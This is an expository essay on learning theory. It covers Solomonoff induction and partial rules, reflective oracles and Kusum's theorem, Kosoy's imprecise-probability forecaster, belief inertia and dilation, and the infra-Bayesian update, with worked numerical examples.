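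Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that M is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture and that a simple inequality accounts for its power. The mixture gives any data at least w times the probability assigned by a hypothesis with weight w. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w), as with the specialists.

M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution. After some history, for example, M might assign 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0, with the remaining 0.1 on programs that print nothing more. Solomonoff also defined a normalized version, which divides each of the two probabilities by their sum. Here it would give 0.67 and 0.33.

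The leak comes from using a class that a computer can list. No program can list all and only the computable probability distributions, because no general method can tell which programs will go on printing. A computer can, however, list all programs and approximate M(x) from below by running more of them for longer. It cannot compute the predictor itself. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each next bit is one that the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

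The main guarantee concerns data from a computable source. Let the error at a bit be 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, quote the standard bound. If a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the predictor's total error over all bits is at most

k · ln 2 + a constant

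For a program of 100 bits, this is 69 plus the constant, however long the sequence. Each wrong guess of a bit requires an error of at least ½, so the number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 times the program's length. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same figure. If the source is a computable probability distribution instead of a single sequence, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The predictor can still fail on exceptional sequences, including some that count as random for their source. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extended earlier proofs of this.

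If the free bits are fair coin flips or the binary digits of pi, the whole sequence of pairs has a computable source, and Solomonoff's predictor learns to copy. The guarantee does not apply if someone chooses the free bits by a process that no program can carry out, such as consulting M's own forecasts. Sterkenburg notes that it is hard to evaluate whether anything in nature is uncomputable in this sense.

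The guarantee has a second weakness that doesn't depend on that question, because k is the number of bits needed to describe the entire source, including the free part. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over film files is very complex. Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to describe and the source of the free bits takes a million. The standard bound then allows a total error of about 693,000, and it doesn't rule out much of that error falling on the bits that follow the rule.

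### Learning the rule when the free bits have no computable source

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that a predictor built from complete hypotheses can find a deterministic partial rule. Such a rule is a program that reads the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are right, the normalized predictor's probability for the right bit converges to 1 at those positions, whatever the other bits are. The theorem requires the program to halt on every history that occurs in the sequence, and they suspect that the result fails if the program may run forever instead of abstaining.

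Their proof concerns programs that break the rule. Since the rule is computable, one can monitor a program's output and cut it off at the first violation. This turns a program that violates the rule at a given point into one that prints a finite string and halts. The probability that M gives to the wrong next bit is therefore at most a constant times the probability that a random program prints exactly the history so far and halts. Along any infinite sequence, this second probability becomes negligible compared with M's probability for the history. The last step was an unpublished result that four mathematicians had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but their own bounds imply the same convergence by a different argument.

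Without normalization, the predictor can fail even on the copying rule. Lattimore and his co-authors proved this by building a sequence from M's forecasts. They start with an empty string z and a number n, and approximate M from below. Whenever the estimate for z0 or z1 rises above 2^(−n), they append the opposite bit to z. Each step leaves more than 2^(−n) of the total probability on the continuation they did not choose, so there are fewer than 2^n steps and z eventually stops growing. At that point neither continuation has a probability above 2^(−n).

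The string z is much more probable than that. A short program can carry out the procedure, since it needs only n, which takes roughly 2 · log₂ n bits to write down. So M(z) is at least about 1/n², up to a constant. With n = 20, and ignoring the constant, z has a probability of at least 1/400, while its two continuations together have at most about 1/524,000. Less than a thousandth of M's weight after z is therefore on programs that print another bit. The rest is on programs that print z and then nothing, such as the one that carries out the procedure.

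Joining such strings together, with n growing fast enough to offset the effect of everything that came before, gives an infinite sequence. Each bit is then written twice. For every program that prints the original sequence up to some bit and stops, another prints the doubled sequence up to the first copy of that bit and stops. After infinitely many free bits, therefore, M has a substantial share of its weight on programs that print nothing more, and its probability for the copied bit is below some fixed value less than 1.

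The missing probability does not go to the wrong bit. According to Lattimore and colleagues, the probability of the correct copied bit always stays above some positive constant. Normalizing does not change which bit is more probable, so a forecaster who always names the more probable bit makes only finitely many mistakes on the copied bits, with or without normalization. The missing probability does matter to someone who uses the raw probabilities as betting odds, and normalizing fixes this.

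### How quickly the error falls

Convergence alone does not limit how many bad forecasts come first. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error on the bits covered by a rule stays below a constant times the length of the rule's shortest program, as the standard bound might suggest. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed in October 2026 that it does not. Their proof uses the rule that every even bit is 0, and they note that repeated bits would serve as well. There are arbitrarily long strings that obey the rule on which the total error over the first N bits is at least of order

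log N / (log log N)²

This growth is very slow. For comparison, if the error on the nth copied bit were 1/n, the total error would be about 7.5 after 1,000 pairs and 14.4 after a million, and it would grow without bound. But the sum of the squared errors would stay below 1.65.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that if each error is raised to the same power, the sum is finite for any power above 1, for every computable rule and every sequence that obeys it. The table gives their results for squared errors, where k is the length of the rule's program in bits. All rows except the last omit constant factors.

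| Rule and predictor | Sum of squared errors | Total error over N bits or labels |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable rule, normalized M | at most k⁴ · 4^k | can grow without limit, but no faster than k² · 2^k · (log N)² · (log log N)² |
| Labels for arbitrary inputs, normalized M | at most k³ · (log k)⁴ | can grow without limit |
| Labels for arbitrary inputs, predictor that gives inputs no probabilities | at most k · ln 2 + a constant | at most k · ln 2 + a constant |

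A limit on the sum of squares also limits the number of large errors. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the number of such errors is at most 100 times the bound. In the first row, the bound roughly quadruples with every extra bit of program. For a rule of 100 bits, 4^k alone is about 10^60. The number of large errors is therefore finite, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for all computable rules.

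The exponential factor arises because there is no complete hypothesis to compare M with. In the standard argument, the probabilities along the sequence multiply, and taking the logarithm of the product turns the weight 2^(−k) into a single added term of k · ln 2. That argument requires a hypothesis that predicts the free bits about as well as M does. Bauwens and Kuznetsov instead compare M with a semimeasure that obeys the rule at each position where the rule applies, and the factor 2^k appears in every comparison.

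They construct that semimeasure through a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice gradually places weights on strings, and each weight stands for M's probability of breaking the rule at that point. Bob responds by placing probabilities on strings. Neither player's total may exceed 1, and neither can take anything back. Alice wins if the ratios of her weights to Bob's probabilities add up to more than a set limit along some sequence. Bob can always keep the sum of the squared ratios below 268, but Alice can slowly push the sum of the ratios themselves past any limit.

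### Labels for arbitrary inputs

In online classification, a learner repeatedly receives an input, predicts its label and then sees the true label. The inputs might be images of handwritten characters, and the labels the characters they show. A simple rule may connect the images to their labels even if nobody can describe how the images arise. The copying rule is the smallest case, where the input is the free bit and the label is the same bit.

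For such rules, the bound in the second row of the table grows only polynomially with the length of the program, if the program runs within some computable time limit fixed in advance. Doubling the rule's length from 100 to 200 bits multiplies the bound by about 14. The reasoning is similar to that behind the halving algorithm, which starts with 2^k candidate rules, predicts each label by majority vote, and after every mistake discards the candidates that voted for the wrong label. Each mistake removes at least half of the candidates, so there can be at most k mistakes. The vote works because every candidate gives a label to every input. Rules of the general kind may apply at different positions, so they can't all vote on each label.

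Even so, normalized M can accumulate an unlimited total error on labels, even if every label is 0. The predictor in the last row of the table avoids this problem. It takes the inputs as given, assigns probabilities only to the labels, and can again be a mixture over programs. Its total error for a 100-bit rule is at most 69 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are. A predictor can therefore do better on the labels by assigning no probabilities to the inputs, just as a partial hypothesis assigns none to free bits. But someone has to specify which parts of the data are inputs, whereas Solomonoff's original predictor infers this.

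### Reflective oracles and Kusum's theorem

M could do as well without being told if its class contained the corrected hypothesis, which follows M's own forecasts on free bits and the rule on copied bits. The standard argument would then apply, because this hypothesis and M have the same loss on every free bit. But no program can compute M's forecasts, so we have no reason to expect the class to contain the corrected hypothesis. Kusum solves this problem by changing the model of computation.

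A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves query the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, after a given history, outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. No oracle could give a definite and correct answer to every such question. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability would be 0, and if it always answered no, the probability would be 1, so either answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability ½, which is the threshold, so the random answer is allowed.

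The oracle also divides any leaked probability between the bits 0 and 1, so every program defines a proper probability distribution. One of these distributions is a predictor, ξ, that gives every string at least as much probability as a weighted mixture of the whole class does. Programs in the class can look up ξ's forecasts and use them. An ordinary computer has no equivalent of this, because M is not computable.

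Kusum's theorem covers any rule that a program can express as an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1. The proof begins by clipping ξ's forecasts to the interval, which leaves a forecast inside the interval unchanged and moves one outside it to the nearest end. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and ξ's forecast is 0.85, the clipped forecast is 0.7. Clipping changes nothing on free bits, where the interval runs from 0 to 1.

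A program can carry out the clipping given ξ's forecasts and the rule, so the clipped predictor belongs to the class. Its description needs K bits for the rule and a fixed number of other bits. ξ therefore gives every string at least 2^(−(K + C)) times the clipped predictor's probability, where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule, so ξ's total log loss exceeds the clipped predictor's by at most (K + C) · ln 2 on every sequence. The free bits add nothing to this difference, however they are generated, because both predictors make the same forecasts on those bits.

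The remaining step shows that clipping helps if the rule is true. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 0.6 and the forecasts are those of the last example, 0.85 for ξ and 0.7 after clipping. The clipped forecast then has the lower expected log loss, by

0.6 · ln(0.7/0.85) + 0.4 · ln(0.3/0.15) ≈ 0.16

Kusum proves that for any true probability inside the interval, the expected improvement is at least 2d², where d is the distance from ξ's forecast to the interval. Here d is 0.15, and 2d² is 0.045. The improvements cannot add up to more than the total allowed by the log-loss comparison. If d_t is the distance at bit t, then

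2 · E(d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …) ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

for every environment that satisfies the rule. The sum has a finite expected value, so the distances tend to 0 with probability one.

If K + C is 100 bits, the right-hand side is 69.3, and the expected sum of squared distances is at most 34.7. Each forecast that misses the interval by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such misses over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 3,470. For misses larger than 0.01, the limit is about 347,000. K depends only on the rule, so these limits are the same whether the free bits come from a simple program, a film archive or an adversary who reads the forecasts. The constant C is unknown, and 100 bits is only an illustration.

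The comparison of log losses gives an even stronger result for the copying rule. The clipped predictor has no loss on copied bits, so ξ's total log loss on them is at most 69.3 on every sequence that obeys the rule. The error at a bit is never larger than the log loss, so ξ's total error on copied bits is also at most 69.3. The total error of normalized M has no such limit. ξ can give the correct copied bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, once for each bit of K + C.

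Kusum also bounds the errors in forecasts of the next m bits together, for any fixed m. For example, the probability that ξ gives to a match before a pair begins converges to 1. If the description still takes 100 bits, the bound allows up to about 7,000 forecasts, on average, to be off by more than 0.1.

ξ has a different guarantee on the free bits. Kusum shows that its forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, this means that if ξ gives infinitely many bits a probability near 0.3 of being 1, about 30% of those bits turn out to be 1. Suppose an adversary gives every free bit the value to which ξ assigns the lower probability. Whenever the forecast for a free bit is between 0.2 and 0.4, the bit will be 1. Because ξ is calibrated, it can make only finitely many forecasts in that range. The adversary still makes every free bit come out against the forecast, but it can't make ξ moderately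 confident in the wrong value infinitely often.

### What remains open for the ordinary predictor

Lattimore and colleagues' theorem covers only rules that fix a bit completely. They left open what happens if the rule gives only a probability, such as a noisy copy that is right 90% of the time. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post, poses a simple version in which the odd bits come from a fair coin and an adversary who sees all earlier bits chooses the even bits in an uncomputable way. The post asks whether the predictor's probability for the odd bits converges to ½. Kusum's theorem implies that it does for ξ, but Kusum notes that the question about probabilistic rules is still unresolved for Solomonoff's original predictor.

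The 2011 theorem also does not cover forecasts about several future bits. In the comments on cousin_it's post, Kosoy pointed out that the theorem applies to a copied bit only after the predictor has seen everything before it. If two future bits are sure to be equal, the theorem does not imply that the predictor gives them the same probability in advance. Kosoy's 2017 theorem covers such forecasts, but its forecaster is not a mixture of complete hypotheses.

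The objection is therefore correct for some idealized predictors, but no computer can run them, because M and every reflective oracle are uncomputable. Sterkenburg doubts that approximating M helps much, because a user must decide when to stop computing and issue a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it.

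For a finite list of rules, though, a designer can put the corrected hypotheses into the mixture directly. The specialist algorithm of Freund and colleagues already amounts to this, since the copying specialist in effect predicts as the learner does on free bits and as the rule does on copied bits. This learner's guarantee covers only the partial rules the designer has listed, whereas ξ covers every computable rule.

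## Rules about properties, ranges and averages

A rule can apply to every observation without determining any of them. Kosoy gives two examples. In one, each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the hypothesis is that the next one is odd. In the other, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the hypothesis is that each value has a probability of at least 0.1.

### An odd number

The first hypothesis allows every distribution that gives 0 and 2 no probability. The chance of an odd number is then exactly 1, while the chances of a 1 and of a 3 can each lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If a bet pays f(x) dollars when the number x comes up, its lower expectation is the smaller of f(1) and f(3).

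A ticket that pays $1 for any odd number is therefore worth $1, but separate tickets on 1 and on 3 are each worth nothing. If the agent wins $1 for naming the correct number, it can toss a fair coin to choose between 1 and 3. This secures 50 cents on average, as long as the correct number cannot depend on the toss. An agent without the hypothesis would have to choose at random among all four numbers, which secures only 25 cents on average.

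The specialists of Freund and colleagues cannot express this rule directly, because it doesn't specify how to divide the probability between 1 and 3. A designer could group the numbers into "odd" and "even" and forecast only the parity. But a second rule, such as "the next number is at least 2", would need a different grouping, and a forecaster that predicts only parity could not combine the two rules to predict a 3.

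Kosoy's forecaster can use both rules because each one makes certain bets safe for the gamblers in the imaginary market. If the forecast gives an odd number a probability of 0.7, a gambler buys the $1 ticket for 70 cents and gains 30 cents whichever odd number comes up. Gamblers cannot keep making this profit forever at the market's prices, so the forecast probability of an odd number has to approach 1.

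### A noisy sensor

The second hypothesis describes a process that the agent observes through a noisy sensor. With probability 0.7 the sensor outputs the real state of the process, and with probability 0.3 it outputs 0, 1 or 2 at random. If the real state is i with probability q_i, the output is i with probability

p_i = 0.7 · q_i + 0.1

The probability that the sensor outputs i is at least 0.1 and at most 0.8, which it reaches when the real state is certain to be i. Conversely, any three probabilities of at least 0.1 that add up to 1 could come from such a sensor. For example, output probabilities of 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24 correspond to real states with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The hypothesis therefore specifies the sensor's noise but doesn't constrain the process that generates the real states.

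For a bet that pays f(x) on output x, the lower expectation is

L(f) = 0.1 · (f(0) + f(1) + f(2)) + 0.7 · min f

The first term comes from the random outputs, and the second comes from assuming that the real state is always the one with the lowest payoff. The table shows what some tickets that pay $1 are worth.

| Ticket pays if the output is | Lowest chance of payment | Highest chance of payment |
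|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with this hypothesis can safely buy a ticket on 0 for less than 10 cents, or sell one for more than 80 cents. At any price in between, both buying and selling could lose money on average. An agent with a single probability for 0 would be willing to buy or sell at every price.

These bets are safe only on average. Suppose the agent buys a ticket on 0 for 9 cents in each of 1,000 rounds. In the worst case, the chance of a 0 is always 0.1, so the agent gains $10 on average but still loses money about 13% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance of a loss falls below one in a thousand. Unlike the gambler who bets on odd numbers and never loses, one who buys underpriced tickets on a sensor output may lose nine bets out of ten. Kosoy's proof therefore uses martingale theory, the mathematics of fair games,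 to allow for bad luck.

The chance of at least 0.1 must hold at every step, given everything observed so far. Suppose nature picks the first output at random and then repeats it forever. Before the sequence starts, each symbol has a chance of one third at every position. After the first output, the other two symbols have no chance of appearing. A sensor with fresh noise at every step could not produce such a sequence.

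### Ranges that teach nothing

A range of probabilities can also describe the result of an action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that chooses between two arms of a slot machine. Each arm pays 1 or nothing. The chance of a payment is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and both chances can change arbitrarily within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payment of at least 0.4 per pull.

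It would do so even if the first arm paid more often for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and lower its chance as soon as the agent pulls it. If there is no such adversary, and the first arm always pays with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4, the agent earns 300 less on average over 1,000 rounds than it would by pulling the first. A Bayesian agent that assumes constant chances, with a uniform prior over both ranges, would also start with the second arm. As its estimate for that arm fell towards 0.4, it would switch to the first, which it expects to pay with probability 0.5, and discover that the probability is 0.7.

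The Bayesian agent learns because it assumes that the chances stay the same. The infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis omits this assumption, which is hard to add because a closed convex set cannot represent "constant but unknown" chances exactly.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and successive tosses are independent. A credal set that contains both possibilities must also contain their even mixture. The mixture gives heads a chance of 0.5 on each toss, but it gives two heads in a row a chance of

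½ · 0.2² + ½ · 0.8² = 0.34

If the tosses were independent, the probability of two heads would be 0.5² = 0.25. Under the mixture it is 0.34, so a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, because the first head is evidence for the coin with the higher bias. The tosses are therefore dependent, even though they are independent under each of the two original distributions.

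As with the urns, mixing makes no difference to a single fixed bet. A ticket that pays $1 for two heads has a lower expectation of 4 cents with or without the mixtures. The convex set also preserves any probability that the two coins share. Both coins, and so every mixture of them, give a 0.68 chance (0.2² + 0.8²) that the first two tosses match. A $1 ticket on a match is therefore worth exactly 68 cents, while a $1 ticket on heads has a lower expectation of 20 cents.

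If the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, the closed convex set contains all mixtures of all biases. De Finetti's theorem shows that these are exactly the distributions in which the order of the results does not matter, so heads followed by tails has the same chance as tails followed by heads. The chance that two tosses match is p² + (1 − p)² for bias p, which is never below ½, so an agent that knows nothing about the bias can bet on a match at even odds without expecting to lose money on average.

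The difficulty appears when the agent tries to learn. Let w be the weight of the 0.8 coin in a mixture. The convex set contains every w from 0 to 1. After nine heads and one tail, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4⁸, or about 65,500. That moves almost every w close to 1, but w = 0 stays at 0, and every value in between is the updated weight for some starting w. The updated set therefore still contains every w from 0 to 1, and the chance of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

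The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia and traces the problem to Levi. Walley accepted it as the natural result of starting with no information, and pointed out that evidence can still narrow sets close to the vacuous one. If w starts between 0.01 and 0.99, for instance, the same ten tosses narrow the chance of heads to between 0.799 and 0.8.

Kosoy's convergence theorem has the same limitation when the whole set is a single hypothesis, because that hypothesis always allows the even mixture. A forecaster could see 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, keep giving each coin half the weight, and still satisfy the theorem.

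Convexity alone does not cause the problem. An agent can decide in advance to predict whichever side has come up more often, and to guess at random after a tie. Under either coin, this policy gets about 79 of 100 tosses right on average, and no mixture of the two coins can lower that average. An agent that instead allows for the chance of heads varying between 0.2 and 0.8 from toss to toss can guarantee an average of only 50, by guessing at random.

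A designer can avoid the difficulty by listing "bias 0.2" and "bias 0.8" as separate hypotheses. By Kosoy's theorem, the forecast then converges to the true one. There are too many biases between 0 and 1 to list, but a countable list can include every range with rational endpoints, such as "the chance of heads is always between 0.63 and 0.64". A coin with a bias of 0.637 satisfies this hypothesis and infinitely many narrower ones. The forecast must approach all of them, so its probability of heads on the next toss converges to 0.637. If the coin slowly wears down and its bias drifts between 0.63 and 0.64, the narrower hypotheses fail, but the forecast still converges to that range.

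### Independence of two quantities

Mixing breaks the independence of two quantities for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two distributions over events X and Y. Each event has a chance of 1/3 under the first distribution and 2/3 under the second, and the events are independent under both. In the even mixture, each event has a chance of 1/2, but the chance that both occur is 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would require. If the distributions are the opinions of two committee members, both members think X is irrelevant to Y, yet X is evidence for Y under their average opinion.

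The resulting convex set is still far more informative than one with no independence assumption. Suppose X and Y may each have any chance between 1/3 and 2/3. The table compares what an agent knows about two bets.

| Bet | All mixtures of independent distributions | Any relation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y both occur | 1/9 to 4/9 | 0 to 2/3 |
| X and Y both occur or both fail | 4/9 to 5/9 | 0 to 1 |

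A ticket that pays $1 if the two events turn out alike is worth about 44 cents in the first case and nothing in the second. The convex set cannot represent the requirement that learning about X never changes the probability of Y.

Separate hypotheses help here too. If a hypothesis fixes the chance of X at 1/3, independence means that the chance of X and Y together is a third of the chance of Y. This is a linear equation, so every mixture satisfies it, whatever the chance of Y. A narrow range for X works almost as well. The chance that both events occur can differ from the product of their separate chances by at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. With both ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, this maximum is 1/36, the difference in the encyclopedia's example. Narrowing the range for X to between 0.33 and 0.34 reduces it to less than 0.001.

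### Averages and events in the distant future

A rule about the expected value of the next observation is easy to express as a credal set, because an expected value is a linear function of the probabilities. If the next number is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and its expected value is 1.5, a ticket that pays the number in dollars is worth exactly $1.50, but the chance of a 3 can be anywhere from 0 to ½. A rule about the average over an infinite sequence behaves differently.

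The distributions that satisfy the rule that the long-run frequency of 1s is one half form a convex set, because mixtures of them also satisfy it. But the set is not closed. If a sequence begins with n 1s and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, its long-run frequency of 1s is one half, whatever n is. As n grows, these sequences converge to the sequence of all 1s, because they agree with it on longer and longer initial stretches. The closure therefore contains the sequence of all 1s, which violates the rule.

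The same construction works for any distribution. Copying its first n bits and then alternating between 0 and 1 gives a distribution that satisfies the rule. Any bet that pays out within the first n bits has the same expected payoff under the copy as under the original. The copies approach the original as n grows, so the closure of the rule contains every distribution.

An agent whose bets all have deadlines loses nothing by taking the closure, because the original rule guaranteed nothing about those bets either. For example, a ticket that pays $1 if at least one of the first million bits is a 0 has a lower expectation of zero under the original rule, because the first million bits could all be 1s and the frequency could still approach one half afterwards.

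The rule "from some time on, all bits are 0" also places no constraint on forecasts. A distribution can match any other on the first n bits and still satisfy the rule by giving only zeros afterwards. In Kosoy's theory, the distributions that a hypothesis allows after a given history are the closure of its members' conditional distributions. For this rule, the closure contains every distribution over continuations, so any forecast satisfies the theorem.

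As with sequences that have a few mismatched pairs, the solution is to use a separate hypothesis for each starting time N. Here, the hypothesis for N is that all bits from bit N onwards are 0. Each hypothesis is closed because it requires certain bits to be 0 with probability 1, and any limit of distributions that meet this requirement also meets it. If the last 1 is bit 1,000, the hypothesis for N = 1,001 is true, and Kosoy's forecaster must converge to it.

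The specialist algorithm bounds the loss from not knowing N. Specialist N wakes at bit N and predicts only zeros from then on. Its starting weight is 1/(N(N + 1)), so the weights of all the specialists add up to 1. Specialist 1,001 has a weight of about one in a million, so if every bit after bit 1,000 is 0, the learner's total loss on those bits is at most 13.8. It can give a 0 a probability of ½ or less at most 19 times after that point, however long the sequence continues. The limit grows with the logarithm of N, so no single limit covers all starting times.

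A hypothesis about a long-run frequency needs a tolerance as well as a starting time. One example is that from bit 1,000 onwards, the fraction of 1s so far stays between 0.45 and 0.55. A list of such hypotheses covering every starting time and a sequence of ever smaller tolerances is countable. If the frequency of 1s in a sequence tends to one half, then for each tolerance the sequence satisfies a hypothesis on the list with a late enough starting time.

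These hypotheses constrain finite stretches. The first 1,000 bits contain between 450 and 550 1s, and the first 2,000 between 900 and 1,100, so the second thousand must contain between 350 and 650. The next bit can usually be either 0 or 1. But if exactly 550 of the first 1,000 bits are 1s, another 1 would raise the fraction above 0.55, so bit 1,001 must be 0. An agent that bets on individual bits can use the rule only when the fraction is this close to a limit.

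### The coin and the fight

So far, learning failed because a convex set contained too many mixtures. Conditioning can also make a set less informative. In an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman, somebody tosses a fair coin while a boxer fights a wrestler. The coin cannot affect the fight, and nobody has any idea who will win, so the boxer's chance of winning, q, may be anything from 0 to 1. Because the chance of heads is fixed at one half, independence is a linear condition, and the joint distributions for all values of q form a credal set.

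| | Boxer wins | Wrestler wins |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Tails | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

Now a reliable witness reports that the two results agree, so either the coin shows heads and the boxer won, or it shows tails and the wrestler won. For every q, the chance of this report was q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = ½. Given the report, the chance of heads is (q/2)/(½) = q. It was exactly ½ before the report, and now it can be anything from 0 to 1. If the witness had reported that the results disagree, the chance of heads would be 1 − q, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

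Philosophers call this widening dilation. Roger White, who used a similar puzzle, objected that the report seems irrelevant to the coin. He also argued that an agent who knows in advance that its probability range will widen whatever it learns should have had the wide range from the start.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to both points. The report is irrelevant only if q is one half. Someone who gives the boxer a 90% chance, for example, should give heads a 90% chance after hearing that the results agree. The range for heads is the same after either report, but the two sets are different, because heads goes with a win for the boxer in one and with a loss in the other. For any particular q, the chance of heads before the report is still the average of the chances after it, ½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½. These replies make the widening easier to understand, but they do not settle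 what the agent should do next.

Suppose the agent will hear the report and then choose between $40 in cash and a ticket that pays $100 for heads. Before the report, always taking the ticket is worth $50 for every q, and always taking the cash is worth $40. Taking the ticket after one report and the cash after the other is worth only $20 in the worst case, so the best plan is to always take the ticket. But after either report, the ticket's lower expectation is $0, because the chance of heads may be 0. An agent that applies Bayes' rule to every distribution and then uses maximin therefore takes the cash after either report, so beforehand it would pay up to $10 not to hear the witness.

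Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2011), explain such reversals by imagining a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set to hurt the agent. The bookie can choose before or after learning what the agent learns, and these are two different games. In the example, a bookie who must choose q before the report cannot hurt an agent that always takes the ticket, since a low q makes the ticket bad after "agree" but good after "disagree". A bookie who already knows the report can hurt the agent by choosing q = 0 after "agree" and q = 1 after "disagree". The agent reverses its choice because its plan is best for the first game and its later choice is best for the second.

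### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the agent in the first game by storing what its plan would have earned in the cases that did not occur. Aryal and colleagues write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b, the offset, is the stored amount. The pair gives a reward f the value

λ · E_μ(f) + b

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let g be the reward under the agent's plan. The update is then

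(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ((1 − L) · g))

The first part keeps only the probability of what the agent saw, without scaling it back up to 1. The second part adds the expected reward from everything the agent did not see.

In the example, the agent plans to take the ticket after either report and then hears that the results agree. If the wrestler was certain to win (q = 0), the ticket would certainly have paid after a report of "disagree". That report had a probability of one half, so the offset is $50. If the boxer was certain to win (q = 1), the ticket would not have paid after that report, so the offset is 0.

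| Choice after "agree" | q = 0 | q = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, Bayes' rule on each distribution | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cash, Bayes' rule on each distribution | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ticket, infra-Bayesian update | 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 |
| Cash, infra-Bayesian update | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 |

The last two rows show the values of complete plans as the agent saw them before the report, so the agent still prefers the ticket. The two extreme values of q are enough for the calculation because the update is linear. It turns a mixture of two members into a mixture of the updated members, so it creates no new corners. Aryal and colleagues' program therefore stores only the corners of each set.

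A final step rescales the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. In the example, this doubles the values, which does not change the ranking. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to both options, and rescaling removes it. The ticket is then worth 100q dollars, as under Bayes' rule.

The update depends on what the agent would have done after the other report. If it had planned to take the cash after "disagree", the offset would be $20 for every q. After "agree", the ticket would then be worth $20 in the worst case and the cash $40, so the agent would take the cash. Taking the cash is the better way to complete this plan, but the plan is then worth only $40 instead of $50. The update preserves the ranking of plans that differ only after the observation, but it does not find the best overall plan for an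 agent that started with a worse one.

Economists had found another way to keep an agent to its plan. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the set, selected according to the observation, the available options and the option the agent chose beforehand. In the coin example, the agent could keep only values of q at or above one half after "agree", and only those at or below one half after "disagree". The ticket would then be worth at least $50 after either report. These were the first update rules that let an agent make choices like those of Ellsberg's subjects and still keep to its plan after every observation that had a chance of occurring. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps all the distributions and adjusts their values instead. Under both approaches, the updated set depends on the agent's goals as well as on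 the evidence.

Sticking to the plan can look strange to the agent later. Suppose somebody offers $99 for the ticket, but only after "agree". Selling it would make the whole plan worth 49.50 + 50 · (1 − q), which is $49.50 if q is 1, whereas keeping the ticket makes the plan worth $50 for every q. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore turns down a certain $99 for a ticket that may be worthless, because the tickets in the two cases insure each other, since whatever makes one unlikely to pay makes the other likely to pay. Someone who has already heard the report may object that the other case is no longer possible and needs no insurance. The argument for the update is that the agent calculated its guarantee before the report, and the guarantee holds only if the agent carries out the plan in both cases.

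## Known laws with an unknown starting state

A law of motion determines how each state of a system leads to the next, but not the state in which the system began. Newton's mechanics, for example, lets us calculate the planets' positions on every later day if we know their positions and velocities on one day. The physicist Eugene Wigner called the laws of nature conditional statements for this reason. The hypothesis that a system follows certain laws from some unknown starting state is therefore a partial hypothesis about what the system will do.

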